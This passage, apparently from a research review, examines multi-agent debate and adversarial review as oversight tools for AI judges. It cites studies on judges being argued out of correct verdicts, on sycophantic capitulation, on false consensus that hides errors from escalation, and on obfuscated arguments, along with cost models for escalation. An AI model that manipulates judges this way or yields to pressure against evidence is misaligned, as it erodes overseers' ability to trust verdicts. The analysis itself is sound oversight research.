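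Stated confidence would not have helped the weaker exchanges. The researchers scored "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75, "medium" as 0.5 and "low" as 0.25, then averaged the squared difference between that probability and the outcome. A model that always reports high confidence scores 0.56 when it is wrong. GLM scored 0.55 when it abandoned a right answer and 0.54 when it kept a wrong one, so it must have reported high confidence in nearly all of those cases. Its scores when it was right imply that it nearly always reported high confidence then too. The theorem by Zhu and colleagues requires confidence to track correctness, and GLM's did not in any useful way.

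The paper has a theorem of its own, that the collaborative format beats debate for a weak enough judge if the consultants are well calibrated. If $\beta$ is the larger of their two calibration errors, the proof gives

$$P(\text{both end on the truth})\ge 1-8\beta.$$

The right-hand side reaches zero at $\beta=0.125$. The four models' errors averaged about 0.25 over all their moves, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, and the case for the format depends on the experiment.

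### An agreement the judge almost never questions

At least 96% of the collaborative exchanges on every set of questions ended in agreement. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 619 exchanges ran to completion. The consultants agreed in 607 of them, and the judge accepted 605 of those agreements. The number of wrong verdicts implies that more than a third of all the exchanges ended in an agreement trap.

The judge's permission to overrule therefore had almost no effect. If $P_T$ is the share of exchanges that end in agreement on the truth, $P_D$ the share that end in disagreement, and $q$ the judge's chance of resolving a disagreement correctly, then

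$$\text{accuracy}\approx P_T+P_D\,q.$$

When $P_D$ is at most 4%, replacing a judge that guesses with one that is always right adds at most two percentage points. This helps explain why debate performed best for the stronger judges in a test with GPT-4o and Claude. Debate leaves the whole dispute to the judge, so a better judge can improve the result.

Many review systems would escalate a case because of the initial disagreement. Here, all 619 cases began as disputes, but only 12 still looked like disputes at the end. Errors remained in the other cases, without the visible disagreement that would have flagged them. A system that uses this format should at least record each participant's position before the conversation starts.

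Giving agents fixed opposing positions prevents easy agreement, but it also puts bad objections into the discussion and can lower accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of multi-agent debate on 13 sets of questions. In one kind, two agents with opposing roles argue for three rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 45.3% on text questions, against 58.2% for a single direct answer. With the stronger GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 60.1% against 66.2%. Standard cooperative discussion beat the direct answer with both models, at 60.0% and 68.7%. A cooperative version that gave each agent a different reasoning method scored below the direct answer, at 55.4% and 64.9%, but still above the opposed roles.

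### Plateaus and loops

When Li and colleagues varied the number of rounds, accuracy fluctuated or leveled off, and on one set of math problems it fell slightly after the first few rounds. Adding agents looked more promising. Going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on those problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on math questions with images. The size of the gain is uncertain because accuracy did not rise steadily as agents were added and each test used only 500 questions. But a gain is plausible, since each new agent makes its own attempt at the problem, while another round mostly recirculates existing attempts.

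They also read 100 failed cases. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent gave the right answer during the discussion, but the final step missed it. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave way to a wrong consensus, or the discussion degenerated into repetition and formatting problems. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion goes wrong. A judge who checks the transcript might correct some of the 17, but would need evidence from outside the discussion for most of the 65.

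*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) measures each round of a debate that has a judge. Two small models receive a short story and the relevant social rule, and decide whether someone's behavior in the story is acceptable in a given country. They exchange feedback and decide again, and a larger model makes the final decision if they still disagree.

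| Rounds | Final decision | Gemma-2 alone | Llama-3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 76.7% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 76.3% | 61.4% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 77.9% | 63.7% |
| 4 | 78.5% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 78.1% | 63.1% |

Four extra rounds did not improve results overall. Gemma-2 improved slightly, but Llama-3 got worse, mainly because it fell into what Ki and colleagues call dead loops, in which the discussion stops making progress. They tested only this pair of models, partly because it ran fastest. The larger model, which served as the judge, scored 79.2% when it answered the questions alone, so even the best result here is barely better than asking the judge directly.

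Loops like these are one reason to cap the number of rounds. Almost every system covered in Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) stops after a fixed number so that it can't run forever.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The failures so far have come from models that give in, repeat themselves or report confidence badly, but more rounds could also fail with two careful debaters and a judge who checks every claim. One reason is the *obfuscated argument*, which reaches a false conclusion through many plausible steps, and neither side can find the bad step with reasonable effort. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020 in *Debate update*, a follow-up to their experiments with human debaters.

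Suppose the advocate argues that an empty list can never reach the averaging function because the data pass through 1,000 small transformations, each of which keeps at least one order in the list. The judge can check any single transformation but doesn't have time to check them all. The reviewer has good general reasons to doubt the conclusion, but every step it looks at seems fine. If exactly one step is wrong and the reviewer challenges a different step at random each round, it has a 0.5% chance of finding the error in five rounds.

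The reviewer could honestly say that there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest reviewer could say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. The judge can't solve this by always siding with the reviewer, which would mean rejecting every long proof, or by always siding with the advocate, which would mean accepting every well-hidden error. The advocate may not know where the flaw is either, so it need not be lying about any particular step.

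In the original case for debate, Irving and colleagues argued that longer exchanges can settle harder questions, but they assumed perfect players, who would find any bad step in an argument at once. Real debaters have limited computing power, and making an error that is hard to find can take far less computation than finding it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which a *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims. The doubter, called the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true and no longer has to identify the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until it reaches a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

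In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 transformations a 99.9% chance of being sound. If errors are independent, the chance that all of them are sound is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, so the estimator can cast serious doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. To discredit those estimates, the prover must know better than the estimator which transformations are sound. Picking one at random and calling 99.9% too low doesn't help the prover on average, because 99.9% is about right for a random transformation. The prover therefore no longer gains an advantage from an error that neither side can find.

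The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to its opponent's. The judge must be reliable on the simple claims at the bottom of the argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the answer.

The 1,000-step argument fails that test even if every step is sound. If the probability of each step drops from 100% to 99.9%, the conclusion goes from certain to probably false, and an estimator may have no practical way to tell 99.9% from 100%. To establish a true conclusion, the prover would need an argument that is less sensitive to such small changes, perhaps one based on a single check, just before the function is called, that rejects empty lists regardless of what happened earlier. The theorem doesn't show that such an argument exists for every true claim,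 or that a language model would find it.

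## Can a rebuttal talk a correct reviewer out of its position?

In the averaging example, suppose the reviewer quotes the unguarded call in the export job, and the advocate replies only that the function is fine. The reply adds no evidence, but many models would withdraw the finding anyway. Qiu and Gill's code review system lost a real bug this way, and the same tendency may partly explain why GPT-4o changed its answer so readily when two models tried to settle a disagreement.

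Since giving way is sometimes right, the switching rates for right and wrong answers have to be kept apart here too.

### One argument, shown two ways

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions in subjects such as logic and medicine. They paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. One answer in each pair was right, and in about half the pairs it was the tested model's.

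In the follow-up condition, the model answered first and then read the opposing argument as a user's reply. In the side-by-side condition, it read both arguments in a single prompt, labeled only as first and second response, and judged which was correct. Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the follow-up contained and how casual it sounded. The table shows averages across the eight models.

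| How the opposing answer appeared | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31.1% | 55.7% | 25 |
| Formal follow-up, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21 |
| Formal follow-up, half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 18 |
| Formal follow-up, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22 |
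| Casual remark on where the arguments part | 38.1% | 58.8% | 21 |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17 |

In every format, models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, so a switch was some evidence that the original answer was wrong. But models switched most often when told "The answer should be C", abandoning three-quarters of their right answers even though the statement gave no reason. The formal answer-only reply contained the same information and caused far fewer switches. It also asked the model to weigh the new answer against its earlier analysis, which could explain part of the gap.

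In the side-by-side format, models abandoned fewer right answers than after the full follow-up, but they also corrected fewer wrong ones. The difference between the two rates improved by only 3.5 points, all of it from two Llama models. For the other six, the average difference was about the same in both formats. GPT-4.1, for example, abandoned 13.4% of its right answers side by side and 23.5% after a follow-up, but its corrections fell by almost as much. For most of these models, the side-by-side format made switching rarer but no more accurate, though GPT-4o mini switched more often.

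The instructions may also have contributed. In the side-by-side prompt, the model was instructed to analyze both lines of reasoning before choosing, while in the full follow-up it was instructed to give only the letter of the answer.

### From two rates to a change in accuracy

Let $a$ be the share of disputed cases in which the original position is right, $c$ the rate at which the model abandons right answers, and $w$ the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. The exchange changes accuracy by

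$$(1-a)\,w-a\,c.$$

If 50 of 100 disputed findings are right, then at the full follow-up's rates the reviewer corrects about 33 wrong findings and abandons about 23 right ones, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 61%. If 80 are right, the reviewer corrects 13 and abandons 36, and accuracy falls from 80% to 57%. At the side-by-side rates, it falls to 66%. The exchange lowers accuracy when more than about 60% of the reviewer's original positions are right at the full follow-up's rates, or more than about 64% at the side-by-side rates.

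This assumes that the rates stay the same when the mix of cases changes, and they may not, but it shows why the choice of advocate matters. On the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues' advocate objected so accurately that the original position was right in at most 15% of disputes. A reviewer that yields too easily does little harm there, though a judge would do even better by always siding with the advocate. An advocate that must object to everything also disputes every correct finding, so a reviewer that yields too easily can then do a lot of damage.

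Real LLM judges have shown the same pattern. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to pick the better of two responses, then argued for the other one. The judges abandoned 45% of the choices that matched human preferences and corrected 54% of those that didn't. Because 68% of their choices matched at the start, they lost about 31 good choices and corrected about 17 bad ones in every 100. Most of the changes did harm, even though a bad choice was more likely to change than a good one.

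### Do newer models still give way?

Models differ widely in how often an argument talks them out of a right answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models an argument against an answer they had got right, without presenting it as anyone's objection. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%. The rate averaged 21% in elementary mathematics and 81% in moral disputes. The experiment challenged only right answers, so it can't show whether the same models would accept a good correction.

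Longer arguments had no consistent effect in that experiment, whereas all the models Kim and Khashabi tested switched more when the formal reply contained more reasoning. The two results may be compatible, because Kim and Khashabi shortened arguments by cutting sentences, while the short arguments from Nikeghbal and colleagues were complete.

Many apparent capitulations may come from models that had no sound answer to defend. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user push a wrong answer for three turns against eight current models with reasoning turned off. On hard logic puzzles, models adopted the wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they couldn't solve it. Of all the concessions that lasted to the end, 84% came right after the first push.

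Yang and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna maximum reasoning, and neither conceded on any puzzle or algebra problem. Some of Sonnet's replies to the largest problems are missing because they exceeded the length limit, but the result is still striking. However, the user only asserted an answer, and a detailed false argument might be more persuasive.

Two models can also have similar switching rates for different reasons. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used arithmetic problems to test how models respond when a user disagrees. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the calculation, and the disagreement made it give up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 17 points. A rebuttal would probably help a review system built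 on Sonnet 4.6 and hurt one built on Haiku 4.5.

Very small models can be more likely to abandon a right answer under pushback than to correct a wrong one. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers but corrected only 13% and 14% of their wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found that this imbalance shrinks as models grow, and that the two rates are about equal by 7 to 8 billion parameters. Even at equal rates, pushback lowers accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time.

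### AI judges under repeated challenge

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested whether nine models would keep their verdicts when challenged on 14 judging tasks. The tasks covered safety, toxicity, political answers and whether a text was written by AI. After each verdict, the judge faced up to ten turns of challenge, either scripted or written by another model that adapted to the judge's replies.

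The last column below averages six kinds of challenge. For the adaptive kind, a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded, which raises the figures.

| Judge | Reasoning on? | Changed when asked the identical question again | Changed under sustained challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | Yes | 11.7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 5.3% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 6.1% | 21% |
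| GPT-5.2 | No | 6.4% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 | No | 3.1% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 3.7% | 41% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | No | 1.1% | 49% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | No | 2.1% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | No | 4.6% | 58% |

Claude 4.6 Opus was the most stable judge when run twice, but it gave up about half its verdicts under challenge, so a team that only reran its judge would have missed the problem. The three judges that held firmest were the only three with reasoning turned on. They come from only two developers, so other differences between the models could explain the pattern, but it fits what Yang and colleagues found.

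In the same experiment, repeating one mild challenge changed few further verdicts after the second turn. Against the adaptive persuader, judges kept about 80% of their verdicts after one turn but only about half after ten. Where the data had correct labels, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the correct label, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. An advocate given more turns can therefore make a judge's verdicts steadily worse.

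These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers chose borderline cases. On an unfiltered sample from one safety dataset, scripted challenges changed 12 to 20% of verdicts, 5 to 13 points lower than on the borderline cases. The adaptive persuader did just as well on the unfiltered sample. None of the tasks involved code review. The judges had also committed to a verdict before the challenge began, unlike a judge who reads the whole exchange and then rules once.

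### The effect of being asked again

Some models change some of their answers simply because they get another turn. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a bare "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed 15 to 34%. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model dropped its verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark. An experiment that compares only "rebuttal" with "no rebuttal" therefore can't separate changes caused by the argument from changes caused by the extra turn.

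A control condition can separate the rebuttal's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Dutta and Moharir gave the model a neutral request to reconsider, and none of 200 verdicts changed, compared with 49% when the challenge argued for the opposite choice. Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation without the user's objection and subtracted the changes that still occurred. Tests of a review system should do this subtraction separately for right and wrong findings, since a neutral second look might correct as many errors as the rebuttal does.

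Side-by-side presentation removes the user who disagrees, but it can't show that the model followed the argument, because the rival answer is still in the prompt. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that models often switch when a rival answer merely appears in the prompt with no speaker attached, and that they are then highly confident in the wrong answer. A judge's confidence after switching is therefore not reliable evidence that it followed the argument either.

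### The opposite risk of stubbornness

A second exchange is pointless if the reviewer never withdraws a finding, so telling or training models to hold their ground can go too far. If the advocate quotes a query showing that the export job loads only customers with orders, the reviewer should withdraw its finding.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's unjustified switching by 33 points, but it also cut the model's correct responses to real evidence by about 50 points. But on questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both. Training the models both to resist pressure and to respond to evidence reduced the problem for most of them but didn't remove it.

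Prompts have the same problem. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that yielding to users and accepting useful corrections are positively correlated across models and mitigations (0.90 for open-weight models). Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested six methods of reducing conformity on 23 open-weight models facing a unanimous group of peers. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers on a broad knowledge test but accepted 15.3 points fewer right corrections.

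Asking models to reason through the question before answering was the exception. On subjects where they could derive the answer themselves, it improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. On hard science questions and factual recall, it improved one but worsened the other.

### Which safeguards have been tested?

Kim and Khashabi tested side-by-side presentation and found that it makes switching rarer, so it is worth using when most original positions are right. They didn't test a separate judge, since the model that compared the answers had written one of them. A judge with no earlier answer to defend or retract seems sensible, and many debate experiments use one, but none of these studies isolates the benefit. *Jagged Judges* gives a reason to have that judge read both positions before giving a verdict, and to keep the advocate from arguing with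 it afterward.

Requiring a reason before any change has limited support. In one of their methods, Hussain and Nielbo told models to change their answer only for a reason they could name, and this had the same trade-off as their other methods. But the models had to answer immediately, with no chance to check anything. Qiu and Gill set a much stricter requirement, a quoted line of code, but its effect on its own is unknown.

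The best-supported safeguard is to let the model check the claim for itself. In the averaging example, the judge, with reasoning turned on, would open the export job and trace what happens to an empty list, instead of asking the reviewer whether it stands by its finding. If the judge can't run such a check and the reviewer withdraws the finding, the withdrawal is weak evidence that the finding was wrong.

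## When is a second exchange better than escalating at once?

Suppose that after the first exchange over the averaging function, the judge still can't tell whether the export job ever passes it an empty list. The judge can rule anyway, let both sides reply once more, or send the case to the engineer who maintains the job. Ruling anyway takes no extra work but risks a mistake, while escalating uses the engineer's valuable time. A second exchange takes little effort, and it's worthwhile if it settles enough cases, accurately enough, to save the engineer some work.

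Many cases need neither a second exchange nor escalation. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, on the pairings where debate helped, judges did about as well with the opening speeches alone as with a full debate, so they could have ruled after the opening speeches.

### The break-even point

Let $C_R$ be the cost of the second exchange, $C_E$ the cost of escalation, and $L$ the cost of a wrong final decision. After the exchange, a share $u$ of cases remains unresolved, and the engineer decides those. The exchange settles the rest and gets a share $a_R$ of them right, whereas the engineer would have got a share $a_E$ right. Assume that the engineer is right on the unresolved cases with probability $b$, whether or not an exchange came first.

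Escalating every case at once then costs, on average,

$$C_E+L\big[(1-u)(1-a_E)+u(1-b)\big].$$

Holding the exchange first and escalating only what it leaves open costs

$$C_R+u\,C_E+L\big[(1-u)(1-a_R)+u(1-b)\big].$$

Errors on the unresolved cases appear in both totals and cancel, so the exchange is cheaper when

$$C_R<(1-u)\big[C_E-L(a_E-a_R)\big].$$

Each case that a second exchange settles avoids one escalation but adds some risk of error. If the expected harm from that added risk outweighs the benefit of avoiding an escalation, the exchange isn't worth holding, even if it uses no resources.

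In an invented example, the exchange costs $0.10 and escalation costs $8. The exchange leaves 40% of cases unresolved. On the cases it settles, it is right 90% of the time, and the engineer would be right 95%. The engineer gets 80% of the unresolved cases right, and a judge who rules at once gets 75% of all cases right. The table gives the average total cost per case for each of the three choices, including the cost of errors.

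| Cost of an error | Rule at once | Second exchange, then escalate the rest | Escalate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | **$5.00** | $6.10 | $10.20 |
| $50 | $12.50 | **$10.30** | $13.50 |
| $200 | $50.00 | $31.30 | **$30.00** |

At $50 per error, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.6 × ($8 − $2.50) = $3.30, far more than the ten cents the exchange costs. At $200 per error, it is 0.6 × ($8 − $10) = −$1.20, so escalating at once is cheaper. The two options cost the same when an error costs about $157. Ruling at once is cheapest when an error costs less than $30.

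The price of the exchange has little effect on the break-even point, which would move only from $157 to $160 if the exchange were free. If the exchange were right 92% of the time instead of 90%, the break-even point would move to about $261. A team choosing between a second exchange and immediate escalation should therefore focus on measuring the accuracy gap between them, which is harder to measure than the price of a model call.

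### When the exchange settles cases wrongly

A low share of unresolved cases can look like success even when it comes from false consensus. Suppose the two sides in the example become too eager to agree. Of the 40 cases in every 100 that used to stay open, they now settle 35, but get only half of those right. A manager would probably still welcome the change, because average spending on exchanges and escalations falls from $3.30 to $0.50 per case.

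But the break-even point falls from $157 to about $56. Overall accuracy is now 75.5%, barely better than the 75% from ruling at once, and the second exchange is never the cheapest choice. The judge should rule at once if an error costs less than about $57, and the system should escalate if it costs more.

Real models can converge this quickly. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct, first alone and then in three rounds where each read the others' verdicts and reasoning. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

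Before the discussion, 16 of the majority's 24 errors had at least one dissenting vote. After three rounds, all 22 remaining errors were unanimous. Escalating every split vote would have caught two-thirds of the errors before the discussion and none after it.

Escalating every initial split vote at once would have sent up about 176 of the 291 programs, or 11 for each error caught. At $8 per escalation, each caught error would have cost $88, which is worth paying to catch a bug that corrupts a payroll but not a misaligned button.

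Shu's judges were a panel of equals with no assigned advocate, and the 291 programs were easier than the original 600 because unreadable verdicts were more common on contested programs. Still, the most useful result for a review system comes from a control in which the judges took a second look without seeing any other verdicts. Unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in the full discussion, so asking the judges again can erase most of the disagreement that would have flagged a case. Shu recommends running any outside check before a second pass, and the same reasoning suggests basing escalation on the first, independent verdicts.

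The disputes that discussion settles may be barely more reliable than the ones it leaves open. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models decide how 1,189 yes-or-no questions about real events had turned out. In the system where the models could discuss their answers, they initially disagreed on 187 questions. They reached agreement on 58 of these and were right 56.9% of the time. On the other 129, the final answer was right 52.7% of the time. If a human would get 95% of the settled questions right, then at the prices in the example, escalating would be the better choice once an error cost more than about $20.

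Kota tested a separate system in which three models answered without discussion. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, their answers were right 97.9% of the time. That covered 47% of the questions, and Kota proposes sending the rest to people. The cutoff for high confidence was the median of the same data, so accuracy might be lower on new questions. The study also didn't measure how accurate the human reviewers would be.

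Kota also found that the system with discussion was less accurate overall, at 76% against 83%, and attributes this to models abandoning right answers in favor of others' confident mistakes. The counts don't support this explanation, because discussion turned 45 right answers wrong and 43 wrong answers right, a net loss of only two. Even where all three models agreed before any discussion, accuracy was 80% in the system with discussion and 88% in the other, so most of the gap must have another cause.

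### What the extra rounds cost

*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* has the clearest cost figures. In its setup, a critic and a defender argue over whether a chatbot's response is unsafe, and all roles use Qwen3-14B, a small model. The table gives agreement with human labels as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last row shows a stronger model judging alone.

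| Rounds | Agreement (kappa) | Cost per 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.759 | $9.03 |

The first round brought most of the improvement. The second round, the closest match to a second exchange, added 0.019 for another 73 cents. At the three-round peak, the small models agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did and cost less than half as much.

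The saving is only $4.90 per 10,000 judgments. If the remaining gap in agreement meant one extra error per 100 judgments, GPT-4o would be the cheaper choice once an error cost more than five cents. These are prices from the summer of 2025, but the point should hold whenever both options are cheap model calls. A second exchange can save much more money when it replaces a person's time than when it replaces a call to a somewhat better model.

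Long coding tasks are different because the model calls are expensive. On the 500 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as a single pass. It fixed 18 more issues than the single pass and 13 more than MARS. If that token ratio is typical across the 500 issues, each of the 18 extra fixes took about as many additional tokens as 97 single-pass attempts.

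That could still be worthwhile if the alternative is an afternoon of an engineer's time. But the experiment didn't compare the review loop with giving the hard issues to a stronger model. Qiu and Gill say the loop may be wasted on easy tasks and suggest using it only when the main agent is uncertain or the change touches high-risk code.

Even on disputed cases, a judge may get some of the benefit of an exchange by reconsidering alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) used 4,900 exam questions and gave the models another turn only on the 1,040 where they disagreed. A majority vote was right 76.2% of the time before that turn. It was right 77.35% of the time whether the models then reconsidered their own answers or read one another's full reasoning, but reading the reasoning took 57% more tokens. A fair test of a second exchange should therefore include a condition where the judge reconsiders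 alone, with the first verdict on record to avoid Shu's problem.

Time can matter as much as money when a programmer is waiting for the result. In *MADIAVE* (2025), models inferred attributes that a description implied but didn't state. Two rounds took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long as one and raised accuracy by 1 to 4.6 points. Weaker models gained more accuracy per extra second.

Much larger gains are possible when the starting judge is poor. *VeRA* (2026) compared a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. With debate, the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 55% to 93%, and the average number of wrong answers accepted per run fell from 24.7 to 3. But the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer, while the single judge used one. Without a comparison to 25 independent judgments per answer, it's hard to say how much of the improvement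 came from the arguing.

### Escalating to a stronger model

Many systems escalate without any argument. In a *cascade*, a cheap judge evaluates every case and passes its low-confidence cases to a stronger judge. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) is an early example that guarantees a certain level of agreement with human judgments.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested cascades on nine sets of human-graded work, including essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The main cheap judge, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer but no explanation. The three stronger judges were language models that cost 29 to 325 times as much.

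On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best language model at less than half the cost. This was true on only four sets when the language models graded all the criteria for a piece of work at once, which is cheaper. The gains in accuracy were small. With these stronger judges, no cascade starting from Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence cutoff with hindsight.

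Jev and the language models make many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the language models' verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. Of those verdicts, 96% gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors about as often.

When the cheap judge and the stronger model make the same errors, the accuracy gap in the break-even formula shrinks for the cases the cheap judge keeps. This protects the saving, because escalating those cases would have corrected few errors. But it also makes the stronger model a poor check on the cheap judge. If a team estimates the gap by having a stronger model recheck a sample of settled cases, the two models' verdicts will mostly match, so the gap will look close to zero and the recheck will miss the errors they share.

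A person might catch those errors, although some may just be cases where reasonable graders differ. Among items graded by several people, the graders had disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

A direct test would take the same disputes after the same first exchange, give some a rebuttal, and escalate the others immediately. No published experiment appears to have done this, but a few systems come close enough to be informative.

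Lee and Kim (2026), in *TRAE*, have three inexpensive models label sentences from company reports and news as environmental, social, governance-related or irrelevant. Uncertain sentences go either to a human expert or to a stronger model that reads an argument for each initial label. The version with arguments matched expert labels more often than a majority vote among the inexpensive models did.

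Part of that gain may come from the stronger model, which the majority vote didn't use. The models also argue only for their own labels and never answer one another. The study treats expert labels as the truth, so the expert is right by definition and the results can't show which route is better value.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, come closer. Their system decides whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. One copy of Llama 3.3 starts by arguing that the passage is relevant, and another that it isn't. Each then criticizes the other's case and may change its answer. If they agree, their label stands, and if they still disagree after two rounds, a person decides.

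The system sent only 3.5% of 700 test cases to a person. On the rest, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 95.2%. The main comparison was with a single model that escalates when its confidence is low.

| Method | Share sent to people | Balanced accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided debate | 3.5% | 95.2% |
| One model, escalates when unsure | 3.5% | 82.1% |
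| One model, escalates when unsure | 25% | 87.8% |
| One model, escalates when unsure | 50% | 96.3% |

To match the debate, the single model had to send about half of the cases to people. At $8 per review, that costs about $400 per 100 cases, compared with $28 for the debate, not counting the cost of running the models.

Accuracy also seems to favor the exchange. Crowd workers, three to a case, scored 93.8% on the whole test set. If they would have been no more accurate than the debate on the cases it settled, escalating those cases to them would have cost more and gained nothing, however serious an error was. Specialists would probably have done better, but they can't serve as a comparison because Ban and colleagues used them to set the correct labels.

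The experiment can't show the value of the second round, because the comparison system had no debate. A comparison with a version that escalated every case still in dispute after one round would have shown this. Ban and colleagues do report that allowing more than two rounds brought no meaningful gain.

Agreement was much more reliable here than among Kota's models, where the disputes settled by discussion came out right only slightly more than half the time. One likely reason is that both copies of Llama were given the passage and the accepted answers, while Kota's models had to interpret search results that were often incomplete or ambiguous. The copies of Llama were also assigned their opening positions, so many of their disputes may not have been real disagreements. A team therefore can't assume that an exchange will be as accurate on hard checks as it is on easy ones.

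### Should the human see the exchange?

If the second exchange fails to settle a case, its transcript may still help the person who has to decide. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides the best evidence that people can use one. Participants chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among participants who instead questioned a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. These results suggest that a person should get both sides of a dispute.

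AI judges gained less from reading similar debates, and some did worse. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So a transcript may be worth giving to a person even if it wouldn't help another model, or would mislead it.

Even after the debate, the human participants were right far less often than GPT-5.2 was before it, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Still, escalation only raises accuracy if the new reviewer knows more than the models do. The engineer who maintains the export job probably does, but a randomly chosen colleague may not.

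When no specialist is available, several readers may be better than one. A majority vote among participants was right 43.1% of the time before they read the debate and 62.5% of the time after. Letting them discuss the case afterward did not help further. Their confidence was also informative, since judgments they rated at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the engineer shouldn't be given the whole transcript. Parrish and colleagues found that rebuttals barely helped human judges who could consult the story themselves, and an engineer with the code open is in much the same position. Kota cites an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Ban and colleagues report that showing annotators the final round of arguments improves their judgments,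 but only about 25 of the 700 cases in their test reached a person.

The effect of the transcript could easily decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. The break-even formula assumed that the human is equally accurate on unresolved cases either way. If reading the exchange changes that accuracy by $d$, the condition becomes

$$C_R<(1-u)\big[C_E-L(a_E-a_R)\big]+u\,L\,d.$$

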